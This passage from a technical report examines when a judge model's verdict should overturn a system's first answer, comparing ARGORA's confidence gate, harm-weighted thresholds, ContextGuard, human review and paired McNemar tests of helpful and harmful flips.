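A judge that reads "the bridge opened in year A" may just agree. The medical study shows that removing the name of the model that wrote the answer does little to prevent this. A stronger precaution is to ask the judge, without mentioning A, when the bridge opened.

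Hiding the first model's answer from the judge stops the judge from copying it or favouring its style, but doesn't remove errors both models would have made anyway. In the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, neither model saw the other's verdict. When the researchers used the models' own yes-or-no answers and adjusted for their tendency to say yes, both models in a pair still accepted 13.3% of false claims.

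Hiding the answer also makes the judge's work harder on tasks like the satisfiability puzzles described earlier, because the judge then has to find a solution instead of just checking one. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on such puzzles, Sudoku and mathematics than on questions that depend on knowledge. For a fact such as the bridge's opening date, checking the answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it, so the judge loses little by answering first.

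None of these studies compares the same judge with and without seeing the first answer, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A sensible compromise is to record the judge's own answer first, as with a human reviewer, then show it the system's answer and reasons and ask for specific errors.

### Giving the judge tools

A judge with a search engine or the ability to run programs can obtain information that neither model learned in training. The studies of judges offer indirect evidence that such tools would help. Lu and colleagues gave their judges no tools, and those judges helped least on questions that depend on knowledge, where a search should help most. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that greater reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources. The speech experiment described earlier provides more direct evidence, since correctors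 with access to the recording spoiled far fewer correct transcripts.

Access to a tool matters only if the judge uses it and finds something relevant. If the judge answers B from memory, it has added no evidence. If it finds the council's minutes, the system should keep them with the verdict. The gate can then treat B as a claim with a source that someone can check, instead of relying on the judge's stated confidence.

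## Setting the rule for when a second signal may overturn the answer

Suppose the system gives year A as the bridge's opening date, a judge model gives year B, and nobody has looked up the date. In 100 such disagreements, suppose the judge's answer is right 55 times, the system's 35 times, and neither 10 times. Always switching to the judge's answer would correct 55 wrong answers and replace 35 right ones with wrong ones, a net gain of 20. The other 10 would still be wrong.

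The gain of 20 assumes that a harmful flip costs the same as a missed repair. If a harmful flip is twice as bad, the 35 spoiled answers count as 70 and outweigh the 55 repairs, so the system should keep A. The general rule is to override when

chance that the second signal is right > harm weight × chance that the system is right,

where the harm weight is how much worse a harmful flip is than a missed repair. The rule follows from the formula Zhang gives for the value of a gate, which credits each helpful flip with one point and charges the harm weight for each harmful one. Accepting only the changes with a positive expected score makes the total as high as possible. Zhang also subtracts the cost of computing a revision. That cost matters when deciding whether to consult the judge, but not once the judge has answered.

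Both mistakes leave the user with a wrong answer, so a designer needs a reason to weight one more heavily. If the year is going on a plaque, a wrong B is about as bad as a wrong A, and the weight should be close to 1. If the town has already published year A, wrongly changing it leads to two public corrections, so the weight should be higher. When only two answers are possible, the judge's answer should overturn the first only if its chance of being right is above weight ÷ (1 + weight). This threshold is 50% for a weight of 1, 67% for 2, 75% for 3 and 91% for 10.

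These chances have to be for the questions where the two disagree, not for all questions. In the earlier example of two models with independent errors, the judge was right on 75% of 1,000 questions but on only 150 of the 350 where the models disagreed. The system was right on the other 200, so the rule would keep the system's answer unless something identified the disagreements in which the judge did better. That could be a difference in confidence, a specific error the judge has found, or a source.

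### ARGORA's rule, step by step

ARGORA bases its rule on confidence. It scores each proposed answer with an argument graph, and then a judge without access to the graph scores the same proposals. Jin and colleagues convert each set of scores into confidences that add up to 1 by dividing each score by the total for its set. In the bridge example, the graph gave A a strength of 0.80 and B a strength of 0.64. Suppose the judge scores them 0.40 and 0.80.

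| | Year A | Year B |
|---|---|---|
| Strength in the graph | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Graph's confidence | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Judge's score | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Judge's confidence | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The two favourites differ, so ARGORA applies its gate:

judge's confidence in its favourite − graph's confidence in its own favourite ≥ threshold.

The threshold is 0 in all the main experiments. Here the difference is 0.667 − 0.556 = 0.111, so the judge passes the threshold. If the judge had given B a confidence of 0.52, the difference would have been −0.036 and the system would have kept A, even though the judge still preferred B.

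After the gate is passed, ARGORA must still find a single link whose removal would make B win in the graph before it can change the answer. Of the four possible cuts shown earlier, only cutting the link from the argument about the road makes B win outright, lowering A to 0.42 and leaving B at 0.64. Removing B's attacker produces a tie, which ARGORA would settle by a fixed rule such as the order of the answers. If that rule favours A, the road argument's link is the only candidate.

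ARGORA then checks whether the removal is worth making, using the following objective, where lower is better:

objective = divergence between graph and judge + 0.05 × average change in strength.

The divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of confidences are. If the graph gives each answer a confidence *p*, the judge gives it *q*, and *m* is the average of the two, then

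divergence = ½ × sum of *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ × sum of *q* ln(*q*/*m*),

with both sums running over the answers. It is 0 when the two sets are identical. The average change in strength covers every argument in every graph, including the answers themselves. The bridge has six, and only A's strength changes, by 0.38, so the average change is 0.38 ÷ 6 = 0.063. After the removal, the graph's confidences are 0.42 ÷ 1.06 = 0.396 for A and 0.604 for B.

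| | Divergence | 0.05 × average change | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every link | 0.0252 | 0 | 0.0252 |
| Remove the road's link | 0.0021 | 0.0032 | 0.0053 |

The removal lowers the objective from about 0.025 to about 0.005, so ARGORA adopts B. If no removal made B win, or none lowered the objective, it would keep A.

The second term is meant to discourage large changes to the graph, but it has little effect here. Even if the judge's confidence in B were only 0.556, just enough to pass the gate, removing the road's link would still lower the objective from 0.0062 to 0.0044. At a confidence of 0.667, ARGORA would keep A only if the weight on the second term rose from 0.05 to above 0.36.

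The penalty also shrinks as the graph grows. If the same discussion had produced 60 arguments and only A's strength changed, the average change would be a tenth as large. The system would then be more likely to cut the road's link only because the experts had said more about other things.

Jin and colleagues tried three other ways to measure the size of a change. One averages only over the arguments whose strength changes, which gives 0.38 for the bridge. The other two count the share of links that the system removes or disconnects, and both give 0.25. With a weight of 0.05, B wins under all four measures. With a weight of 0.1, B still wins under the standard measure, but A survives under the other three. Jin and colleagues report that the choice of measure mainly shifts the weight at which overrides stop, so a designer who changes the measure must choose the weight again. With their standard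 settings, very few answers changed in tests.

### Comparing two kinds of confidence

ARGORA's gate resembles the general rule, but it compares the judge's confidence in B with the graph's confidence in A. Those numbers come from different procedures, and nobody has checked whether 0.6 from one means the same as 0.6 from the other.

The graph's confidence is a ratio of argument strengths, which start from grades for relevance, support and logic. In the grading prompt, Jin and colleagues told the model to treat 0.5 as adequate and to give most arguments between 0.30 and 0.70, because it otherwise tended to give almost everything 0.8 or more. This probably makes the grades more useful for comparing arguments, but it also means that the graph's confidence depends partly on the prompt. A graph confidence of 0.556 for year A doesn't mean that such answers are right 55.6% of the time.

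The gate does have a justification in one special case. Suppose that there are only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and that the graph and the judge give independent and accurate probabilities. Then

odds that B is right = judge's odds for B × graph's odds for B.

For the bridge, the odds of B over A are (0.667 ÷ 0.333) × (0.444 ÷ 0.556) = 1.6, so B is 62% likely. With the judge's confidence at 0.52, the odds are 0.87 and B is 46% likely. B is more likely than A exactly when the judge's confidence in B exceeds the graph's confidence in A, so a threshold of 0 is right when both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

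Even in this ideal case, no single threshold matches a given harm weight, so a designer who worries more about harmful flips cannot account for that just by raising the threshold.

| Graph's confidence in A | Judge's confidence needed in B, harm weight 1 | Judge's confidence needed in B, harm weight 2 | Threshold needed for weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.714 | 0.159 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.889 | 0.089 |
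| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.947 | 0.047 |

Requiring the judge's confidence to exceed the graph's by 0.159 would be right for the bridge, but it would make a graph confidence of 0.90 impossible to overturn, because the judge would need a confidence above 1. Comparing odds avoids this problem. The system should switch to B only if the judge's odds for B exceed the harm weight times the graph's odds for A. At a weight of 2, the judge needs a confidence of 0.714 to overturn the bridge answer but has only 0.667, so the system keeps A.

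ARGORA doesn't meet the conditions of the special case, because its judge isn't independent of the graph. Many disagreements between the judge and the graph are also close to ties. On medical exam questions where they favoured different answers, the median divergence was only 0.0004. With two possible answers, that could mean one gave A a confidence of 0.514 and the other 0.486. Small biases in the model's scoring could easily decide such a case.

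A designer can replace the assumption with measured accuracy from past disagreements. The system logs each disagreement where the correct answer later became known, along with both confidences, and groups the cases by how far the judge's odds exceeded the graph's. If the judge was right in 55% of one group and the system in 35%, the designer uses those percentages as the chances in the general rule. When disagreements are rare, collecting enough of them takes many questions. The 136 disagreements from ARGORA's tests could probably support at most two or three broad groups.

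### Removing an argument to match a verdict

The other problem with ARGORA's rule is that it can remove a reason the judge never addressed. In the example, the system cut the argument about the road, although the judge had said nothing about it. The judge gave B a higher score, and the search then found that cutting this link was the only way to make the graph's answer match the judge's.

The road argument was mistaken, but ARGORA would have removed the same link if the argument had been true. The judge might have preferred B because of the guidebook, or for no good reason. ARGORA's report on each decision records which link the system removed, and a reader could easily conclude that the system had found a flaw in the road argument.

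The search can also block a correction for reasons that have little to do with the judge. If A had a second supporter with a strength of 0.8, A's strength would be 0.864. Removing either supporter would leave A at 0.80, ahead of B's 0.64, and removing B's attacker would raise B only to 0.80. No single removal would make B win, so the system would keep A even if the judge were certain of B and correct.

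Similarly, two experts may propose year A in different words. ARGORA merges proposals only when their text matches exactly, so it builds a separate graph for each. If A's strength is 0.80 in both graphs, weakening it in one still leaves it ahead of B in the other. Jin and colleagues limit the search to one link to save computation, but the limit also protects any answer with two strong cases behind it. That protection is sensible if the cases are independent, but it doesn't help if both repeat the same mistake.

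Separating the verdict from the reasons would be clearer. When the gate favours B, the system can return B, leave the graph unchanged, and record that the judge disagreed with the graph. It should change the argument about the road only in response to a challenge to that particular argument. The record then shows an unexplained disagreement, which is less satisfying to read but more accurate.

### Protecting the parts that are already right

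ARGORA accepts or rejects a whole answer. But a long answer can be only partly wrong, and a revision that fixes one part may damage another. *ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for this situation.

The model writes a draft and then makes four lists: requirements the draft meets, facts it uses correctly, things it may have missed, and things that may be wrong. Checks specific to the type of task, such as whether the steps of a procedure are in the right order, add items to these lists. The doubtful items form a fix set, and the confirmed items form a protection set. If the fix set is empty, the draft stands. Otherwise, the model revises the draft once, with instructions to change only what is in the fix set and leave everything in the protection set alone.

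A final check compares the revision with the draft. The system discards the revision and restores the draft in any of three cases:

- the revision is much shorter than the draft;
- it has lost or contradicted something in the protection set;
- it has broken the draft's structure, such as a table or a numbered list, when nothing in the fix set called for that.

The test was CL-Bench, a set of 1,899 tasks in which a model must follow long documents supplied with the question. Tasks have 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer counts only if it meets them all, so a careless revision can make a correct answer fail by breaking just one. If a revision had an independent 2% chance of breaking each of 16 requirements, it would spoil 28% of the answers that had met all of them.

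With ContextGuard, the share of tasks solved rose from 9.6% to 13.9% on the small Qwen3.5-4B model and from 10.4% to 15.8% on the 9B version. Ordinary self-review brought the 4B model to 10.5%. When Jin, Wang and colleagues removed the two lists of confirmed items, the 4B model solved only 11.1%, so protecting those items seems to account for much of the gain. They did not test the system without the step that restores the draft, so that step's contribution is unknown. On 57 tasks that involved instructional procedures, the number solved fell from 8 to 3 with ContextGuard.

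ContextGuard has no second signal, because the model that wrote the draft also decides what to protect. If the model wrongly lists "the bridge opened in year A" as a confirmed fact, the guard protects the mistake. The checks on length and structure wouldn't help, because replacing one year with another changes neither. This approach suits long answers whose requirements are written in the supplied documents, because the model can compare its draft with them. For a single remembered fact, its reliability depends on how well the model assesses its own answer.

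### Keeping the answer unless the verdict is clear

A simpler guard is to ask for a verdict of "keep" or "change" and to keep the answer unless the reply is clearly "change". In one such run from Zhang's records, OLMo-3-7B reviewed its own answers to the 1,319 GSM8K mathematics problems. The model gave an explicit "keep" verdict in 869 cases, the system kept the answer by default in another 432, and the remaining 18 bypassed the verdict rule. The number of right answers was 533 both before and after the review, and no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

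The guard prevented all harm, but the review repaired none of the 786 wrong answers. About a third of the verdicts were defaults, which could mean that the model often failed to give a usable reply, perhaps partly because each reply was limited to 256 tokens. Someone who saw only that accuracy hadn't changed might think the model had carefully considered each answer and found nothing it could improve. A system with this guard should therefore count explicit and default verdicts separately, and if the share of defaults is high, the designer should fix the prompt or the code that reads the replies.

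Keeping the original answer by default is still the right starting point when changing it is riskier than leaving it. A missing reply, a network fault or a garbled verdict is not evidence of when the bridge opened, so none of them should change the year. But the default needs to be paired with a rule that can sometimes recommend a change, because on its own it gives the same results as having no judge.

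### Requiring a stated error

A designer can also require the judge to say what is wrong with the answer. The system would then ignore "I prefer B", but it could check a specific claim such as "the road on the far bank opened two years after A".

This helps only if the stated errors are real. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a model revise its answers to tasks with explicit instructions, using different kinds of feedback. Its first answers met 84% of the instructions.

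| Feedback before revision | Instructions met |
|---|---|
| Complaints from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions | 70% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% |
| An exact list of the instructions the answer had broken | 90% |

The exact list did three points better than a bare request to revise, while the uninformed complaints did 17 points worse. Withholding the instructions entirely is an extreme condition, but the judge's complaints did nearly as much damage in a smaller, exploratory test where it saw the user's request without the specific constraints. Each further round of uninformed feedback also made the answers worse. A false but specific complaint may be more harmful than a vague one because it identifies a correct part for the model to change.

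Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak also give an example of an error that a judge couldn't have found from the answer alone. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed to one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A system can automatically check at least part of a complaint like that, by confirming that the passage contains those figures.

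In another of their experiments, requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. With that many false complaints remaining, a citation should lead to a check but should not by itself change the answer.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) sorts the mistakes by cause. It compares the normal verdict of a tool-using judge with the verdict the same judge gives after a cue. When the cue turns a right verdict into a wrong one, another model classifies the cause. The judge may have stated a fact that its observations didn't support, skipped a decisive check, or had the right evidence but explained it away. A gate can look for the first two by comparing the stated error with the judge's record of searches and results. The third is harder to detect because the evidence is present and only the interpretation is wrong.

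The same scheme has a category for verdicts that are right only because the judge deferred to a cue that happened to be correct. So a flip to the correct answer doesn't prove that the stated error was real. If the judge rejects the argument about the road for a made-up reason and B happens to be right, the system ends up with a correct answer and a false explanation.

Requiring a judge to discuss errors can also change its written ruling without affecting its decision. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), models acting as court judges wrote rulings based on material that contained a planted error by counsel. An instruction to confront errors raised the share of rulings that explicitly corrected the mistake from 9% to 25%, and from 53% to 84% for Claude Opus 5. But it did not change how often the judges adopted the error, which was rare to begin with, at 111 of 3,832 rulings. Stating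 an error is useful mainly because someone else can check it, and a designer shouldn't expect the requirement alone to make the judge more accurate.

For the bridge, the system can search for the road's opening date. If the search confirms the judge's claim, the system can add that claim to the graph as an attack on the road argument, as in the earlier example, and B wins. The answer is the same as under ARGORA's rule, but the graph now contains a reason that anyone can verify. If the search fails to confirm the date, the answer remains A.

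### Sending disagreements to a person

These guards can do little about the 10 in 100 disagreements where both answers are wrong. A person who looks up the date can correct those too, and an extension of the general rule shows when the lookup is worth the time.

With the chances given at the start, keeping A leaves 65 of every 100 answers wrong, and adopting B leaves 45 wrong. If all errors count equally, a reviewer who always finds the right answer is worth using when a review costs less than 45% of the cost of a wrong answer. With a harm weight of 2, adopting B counts as 35 × 2 + 10 = 80 wrong answers and keeping A counts as 65, so keeping A is the better automatic choice. A review is then worth up to 65% of the cost of leaving an answer wrong. Real reviewers make mistakes, which lowers both limits.

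When the judge disagrees, a system can therefore keep A if the judge's case is weak, adopt B if it is very strong, and send the remaining cases to a person. A higher harm weight makes automatic overrides rarer and leaves more cases for review. When disagreements are as rare as they are in ARGORA, a person may be able to check them all.

The system, not the judge, should decide which cases a person sees. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that judges give undecided verdicts too rarely, even when their instructions allow them. In one condition, judges had to list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it, and some listed evidence on both sides but still gave a one-sided verdict. A simple rule can catch these cases by sending any case to a person if the judge's own list contains substantial evidence on each side, whatever the verdict. For the bridge, a judge might list the guidebook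 in favour of B and the builder's earlier closure against it, then confidently answer B. The system should still send this case to a person, because the conflicting evidence should outweigh the judge's confidence.

### Choosing among the guards

The guards would handle the same disagreement differently. In the table, the judge prefers B with a confidence of 0.667 and mentions the road's later opening, but gives no source.

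| Guard | Answer the system returns | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General rule, harm weight 1 | B, at 62% against 38% | The chances rest on confidences that nobody has calibrated |
| General rule, harm weight 2 | A | The same |
| ARGORA's rule | B, after cutting the road's link | The cut doesn't depend on whether the road argument is false |
| Protected revision | A, if the model has listed the year as confirmed | The model may protect its own mistake |
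| Keep by default | B if the verdict clearly says "change", otherwise A | Unclear replies can hide valid objections |
| Stated error | A, until a check confirms the road's date | The judge may invent an error or miss the real one |
| Review by a person | The year the person finds | Reviews take time, and the person may be wrong |

For a short factual answer such as a year, it is most sensible to keep A by default, ask the judge for a specific error, and check that error before changing anything. If the check is conclusive, the system doesn't need to compare the two confidences. Otherwise, it should send the case to a person if a review costs little enough, and if not, apply the general rule with probabilities estimated from past disagreements. A new system has no such record, so it should keep A in those cases and log what the judge preferred until enough of the true answers are known.

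## Testing whether corrections do more good than harm

Once a system has logged enough disagreements, its designer can check whether the corrections were worth making. The method is to compare each question's answer before revision with its answer afterwards:

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the ones the system will face. Keep them apart from any questions that helped to choose prompts or thresholds.
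2. For each question, record the first answer, the second signal's answer, the gate's decision and the final answer.
3. Count the helpful and harmful flips.
4. Compare the final answers with those from three simpler policies: never revising, always accepting the second signal's answer, and taking a majority vote among independent answers at the same total cost.
5. Apply McNemar's exact test to each comparison.

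Only the vote requires extra runs. A gate chooses between two recorded answers, so the designer can work out what any threshold would have done without running the models again. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) test gates this way and also compare them with a gate that accepts the same share of revisions at random. If the real gate does no better than the random one, it limits the number of revisions but doesn't pick out the good ones.

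Pairing the answers also reduces the number of questions needed, because a hard question is equally hard before and after revision. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. The paired calculation typically needed fewer than half as many questions as the usual formula for separate samples.

### Ruling out luck

McNemar's test looks only at the flips. If revision did as much harm as good, each flip would be equally likely to be helpful or harmful, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of getting at least as many helpful flips as the test found if that were true. With *h* helpful flips out of *T* in total,

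p = (number of ways *T* coin tosses can give *h* or more heads) ÷ 2^*T*.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ARGORA's arguments produced 14 helpful flips and 5 harmful ones. If helpful and harmful flips were equally likely, the probability of at least 14 helpful flips out of 19 would be 16,664 ÷ 524,288, so p = 0.032. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, there were 8 helpful flips and 4 harmful ones. Chance alone would produce a result at least that favorable nearly a fifth of the time (p = 794 ÷ 4,096 = 0.194). Only the MedQA result is below 0.05, the threshold researchers usually use for evidence of a real effect.

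Both sets had 500 questions, so the size of a benchmark is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Four flips are too few to reach p = 0.05, since even four helpful flips and no harmful ones give p = 0.0625.

Jin and colleagues test only for improvement and give no p-value when harmful flips outnumber helpful ones. A designer should also test for harm. The two-sided version of the test checks for both improvement and harm, and it doubles the MedQA p-value to 0.064.

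The test can also account for the harm weight. At a weight of 2, the flips are worthwhile only if helpful ones outnumber harmful ones by more than two to one, so the coin should come up heads two thirds of the time instead of half. For 14 helpful flips against 5 harmful ones, that gives p = 0.35, so the MedQA result would be weak evidence that the flips were worth making.

A good balance of flips can also come from a poor starting point. In one experiment, Jin and colleagues gave every argument the same initial score, which made the choice of the "before" answer essentially arbitrary. The flips on TruthfulQA then looked much better, with 18 answers changing from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong (p = 0.005). But the 13 extra right answers only brought the total to 437, the same as the standard version's total before its arguments changed any answers. The "before" answer in a test should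 therefore be the best answer the system can give without revision.

### What ARGORA's arguments added

ARGORA's argument stage starts with the proposal that has the highest base score and ends with the one that is strongest after the arguments are taken into account. The table shows its results with GPT-4o-mini, before any override by the judge. The three MuSR sets contain questions about long stories, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro contains questions on many subjects, each with ten options. The single answers and the votes come from the same model, with a step-by-step prompt like ARGORA's.

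| Benchmark | Questions | Single answer | Vote of three | ARGORA | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 500 | 60.2% | 61.8% | 63.8% | 20 | 11 | 0.074 |
| MedQA | 500 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 14 | 5 | 0.032 |
| TruthfulQA | 500 | 82.6% | 82.4% | 88.2% | 8 | 4 | 0.194 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 42.9% | 45.9% | 45.0% | 12 | 10 | 0.416 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 250 | 60.4% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 14 | 7 | 0.095 |
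| MuSR, object placement | 256 | 50.3% | 51.1% | 52.3% | 7 | 11 | none given |
| MuSR, team allocation | 250 | 54.8% | 53.2% | 56.4% | 9 | 8 | 0.500 |

ARGORA beat this vote on five of the seven sets. With a plainer prompt, the vote reached 82.2% on MedQA, ahead of ARGORA, and a single answer tied with ARGORA on object placement.

Across all seven sets, there were 84 helpful flips and 56 harmful ones. Helpful flips would lead by at least this much by luck about 1% of the time, so the arguments probably helped overall. But they added a net of only 28 right answers in 2,454 questions, raising accuracy by 1.1 percentage points.

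ARGORA's lead over the vote was larger, about 56 answers, so roughly half of it was there before the arguments counted. On TruthfulQA, 25 of the 29 answers in its lead were there before the arguments counted. Collecting proposals from several differently prompted experts and scoring them may provide much of the benefit without the debate.

Jin and colleagues repeated the test on the five hardest sets with GPT-5-mini and five experts. Helpful flips again outnumbered harmful ones, by 75 to 52. The best result was on team allocation, with 17 helpful flips and 3 harmful ones (p = 0.001), compared with 9 and 8 for the weaker model. Jin and colleagues suggest that debate helps only if the model can keep track of a long story.

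On GPQA Diamond, however, GPT-5-mini made 9 helpful flips and 14 harmful ones. Chance alone would produce at least that many harmful flips about 20% of the time. On object placement, GPT-4o-mini made 7 helpful flips and 11 harmful ones, and the corresponding probability is about 24%. These results don't prove that the arguments did harm, but they give no reason to use them on those tasks.

With GPT-4o-mini, adding a second or third round of debate didn't reliably improve accuracy. It raised accuracy on object placement but lowered it or left it about the same on the other tasks, and the time per question on MMLU-Pro rose from 129 to 233 seconds.

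Jin and colleagues also describe a single invented report of a ransomware attack, which ARGORA correctly identified as fabricated using a small Qwen model. The same Qwen model working alone and the larger GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted the report as real. Jin and colleagues use this example to illustrate ARGORA's explanations. It is weak evidence of accuracy, because one helpful flip and no harmful ones gives p = 0.5, and a system that called every report fabricated would also have been right.

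### Comparing with a vote at the same cost

Even when revision fixes more answers than it spoils, a simpler use of the same computation might do better. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), groups of three small models that debated for three rounds scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single model on three sets of questions, and helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones throughout. But a majority vote among nine independent answers, which used about as much computation, matched the debate on two of those sets and beat it by 2.3 points on the third.

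Several other studies found similar results. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the gains from debate to majority voting. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate was only slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that debate among copies of a small model used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as having each copy correct itself alone, for equal or lower accuracy. They also ran a control in which the models received reasoning from unrelated problems. A similar control can test whether a judge's comments are what fixed the answers, since they aren't if irrelevant reasoning corrects just as many.

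*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports a conflicting result. At comparable cost, a method that passes answers through several layers of different models reached 71.4%, compared with 70.0% for the best debate and 68.7% for the best vote. The result could differ for a new system, so each designer has to run the comparison.

Jin and colleagues describe their vote as matched to ARGORA in computation, but they matched only the number of answers to the number of experts. ARGORA uses far more computation than it takes to generate three separate answers. If three experts propose three different answers, it makes nine calls to the model just to collect the first level of arguments, then more for reviews, rebuttals and scores. They also report setting the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to zero. This makes the three answers much alike, so the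 vote has fewer independent mistakes to cancel out. A vote that used as much computation as ARGORA could include many more answers, with more variety.

With GPT-5-mini, ARGORA's advantage disappeared even against the vote that used less compute. Each got about 1,050 of the 1,454 questions right. On team allocation, where 17 flips had helped ARGORA and 3 had hurt it, ARGORA scored 77.6% after the override and the vote scored 79.6%. The arguments had improved on ARGORA's starting answers, but those answers were much less accurate than the vote.

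The comparison with a vote should also be paired, by counting the questions that only one of them gets right. With GPT-4o-mini, the published accuracies settle the comparison only for TruthfulQA, where ARGORA got 59 questions wrong and the vote got 88 wrong. Even if they never missed the same question, only ARGORA would be right on 88 questions and only the vote on 59, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. On the other sets, the result depends on how many questions both got wrong.

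### What the override and its gate added

Jin and colleagues tested the judge's overrides in 280 configurations, combining four measures of how much an override disturbs the graph, ten weights for that disturbance, and seven sets of questions. The overrides did no net harm in 247 configurations (88%) with the gate and in 161 (57.5%) without it.

Those figures make the gate look better than it is, because a configuration that never changes an answer counts as doing no net harm. A gate that blocked every correction would score 280 out of 280. Jin and colleagues' full grid of results can be sorted by what happened in each configuration.

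| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Changed no answer from right to wrong or wrong to right | 205 | 68 |
| Changed some answers, with no net harm | 42 | 93 |
| Changed some answers, with net harm | 33 | 119 |

Among configurations that changed at least one decision, 56% did no net harm with the gate, compared with 44% without it. This comparison rests on very few cases because the configurations reuse the same questions. All 33 harmful configurations with the gate had one harmful flip and no helpful ones, and 27 of them were on MMLU-Pro, where the same question may have caused the loss each time.

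The default configuration is more informative because it counts each question once. The table breaks down the 136 disagreements between the judge and the graph.

| Benchmark | Disagreements | With the gate: helpful / harmful | Without the gate: helpful / harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 41 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 3 |
| MedQA | 16 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 2 |
| TruthfulQA | 12 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 27 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 4 |
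| MuSR, murder mysteries | 13 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| MuSR, object placement | 11 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 16 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Total | 136 | 3 / 1 | 11 / 19 |

The gated override answered two more of the 2,454 questions correctly than never overriding did (p = 0.31). The gate blocked 18 harmful flips and 8 helpful ones, an improvement over allowing every override (p = 0.038). There is therefore some evidence that gating overrides is better than allowing all of them, but almost none that it is better than never overriding.

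It is also unclear how well the gate distinguishes helpful overrides from harmful ones. Most of the ungated flips were harmful, so blocking nearly all of them was bound to help. A gate that let through four of the 30 flips at random would let through at least three helpful ones about 13% of the time.

### How many cases a test needs

The gated override might still be useful, since four flips are too few to show much either way. The number of flips needed depends on how strongly they favour repair. If *s* is the true share of flips that are helpful, then

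flips needed ≈ ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*s*(1 − *s*))) ÷ (*s* − 0.5))².

The 1.645 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If helpful flips truly outnumber harmful ones two to one, *s* is 2/3 and the formula gives about 54 flips. The exact test needs a few more.

ARGORA's gated override produced one flip per 614 questions, so collecting 54 flips would take about 33,000 questions. Its argument stage changed answers much more often and would reach 54 flips in fewer than 1,000 questions.

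| True ratio of helpful to harmful flips | Flips needed | Questions at the argument stage's rate | Questions at the gated override's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 153 | 2,700 | 94,000 |
| 2 to 1 | 54 | 950 | 33,000 |
| 3 to 1 | 23 | 400 | 14,000 |

At ARGORA's average of about 110 seconds per question, running 33,000 questions one after another would take six weeks. A designer can run the system without knowing the right answers and then look up only those for questions where the override changed the answer, because the test ignores the rest. For a system that answers questions about bridges, that means perhaps 60 or 70 archive lookups instead of 33,000.

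A p-value just under 0.05 is also weaker support than many readers assume. Kotawala divides the number of questions in a test by the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size with a two-sided test. For a gain like the one on MedQA, the number needed is about 900. The test had 500, so another test of the same size could easily miss the gain.

Borderline results can depend on which version of the test the designer uses. When Kotawala compared two models on 10,042 questions, an approximate version of McNemar's test gave p = 0.049 and the exact version gave p = 0.054. Choosing the exact test in advance removes the temptation to report whichever p-value is lower.

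It is also easy to underestimate the sample size needed. Three widely used tools give the number of cases per group for separate samples, and adjusting that figure for pairing in the obvious way gives about half the number required. In Kotawala's example, this adjustment gave 515 questions when 1,028 were needed.

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. If twenty questions concern bridges described in the same faulty guidebook, a judge that trusts the guidebook may get all twenty wrong, and the test would count one mistake as twenty. On one leaderboard, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably. The number rose to 6 when Kotawala allowed for similarities among questions on the same subject.

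### Unreadable answers counted as mistakes

A scoring program usually extracts the final answer from a longer piece of text. If a model reaches its length limit or doesn't follow the required format, the program finds no answer and marks the response wrong. A revision that merely states the same answer properly then counts as a helpful flip.

Chen and colleagues separate this effect from real changes of answer:

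change in accuracy = change where both answers are readable + gain from answers that become readable − loss from answers that become unreadable.

In the study, models reviewed their own answers without a second signal, but the same error can affect any comparison of answers before and after revision. The table gives four of the study's results for Qwen3.5 models, in percentage points. MMLU covers many subjects, TriviaQA has questions with short factual answers, and ARC has school science questions.

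| Model and questions | Total change | Both answers readable | Became readable | Became unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0 |
| 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
| 2B, ARC | −2.3 | −5.3 | +3.3 | −0.3 |
| 4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0 |

On MMLU, the 2B model did worse after revision on questions where both its original and revised answers were readable, even though its overall score appeared to rise by eight points. On TriviaQA, the 4B model's small gain came almost entirely from real changes to its answers.

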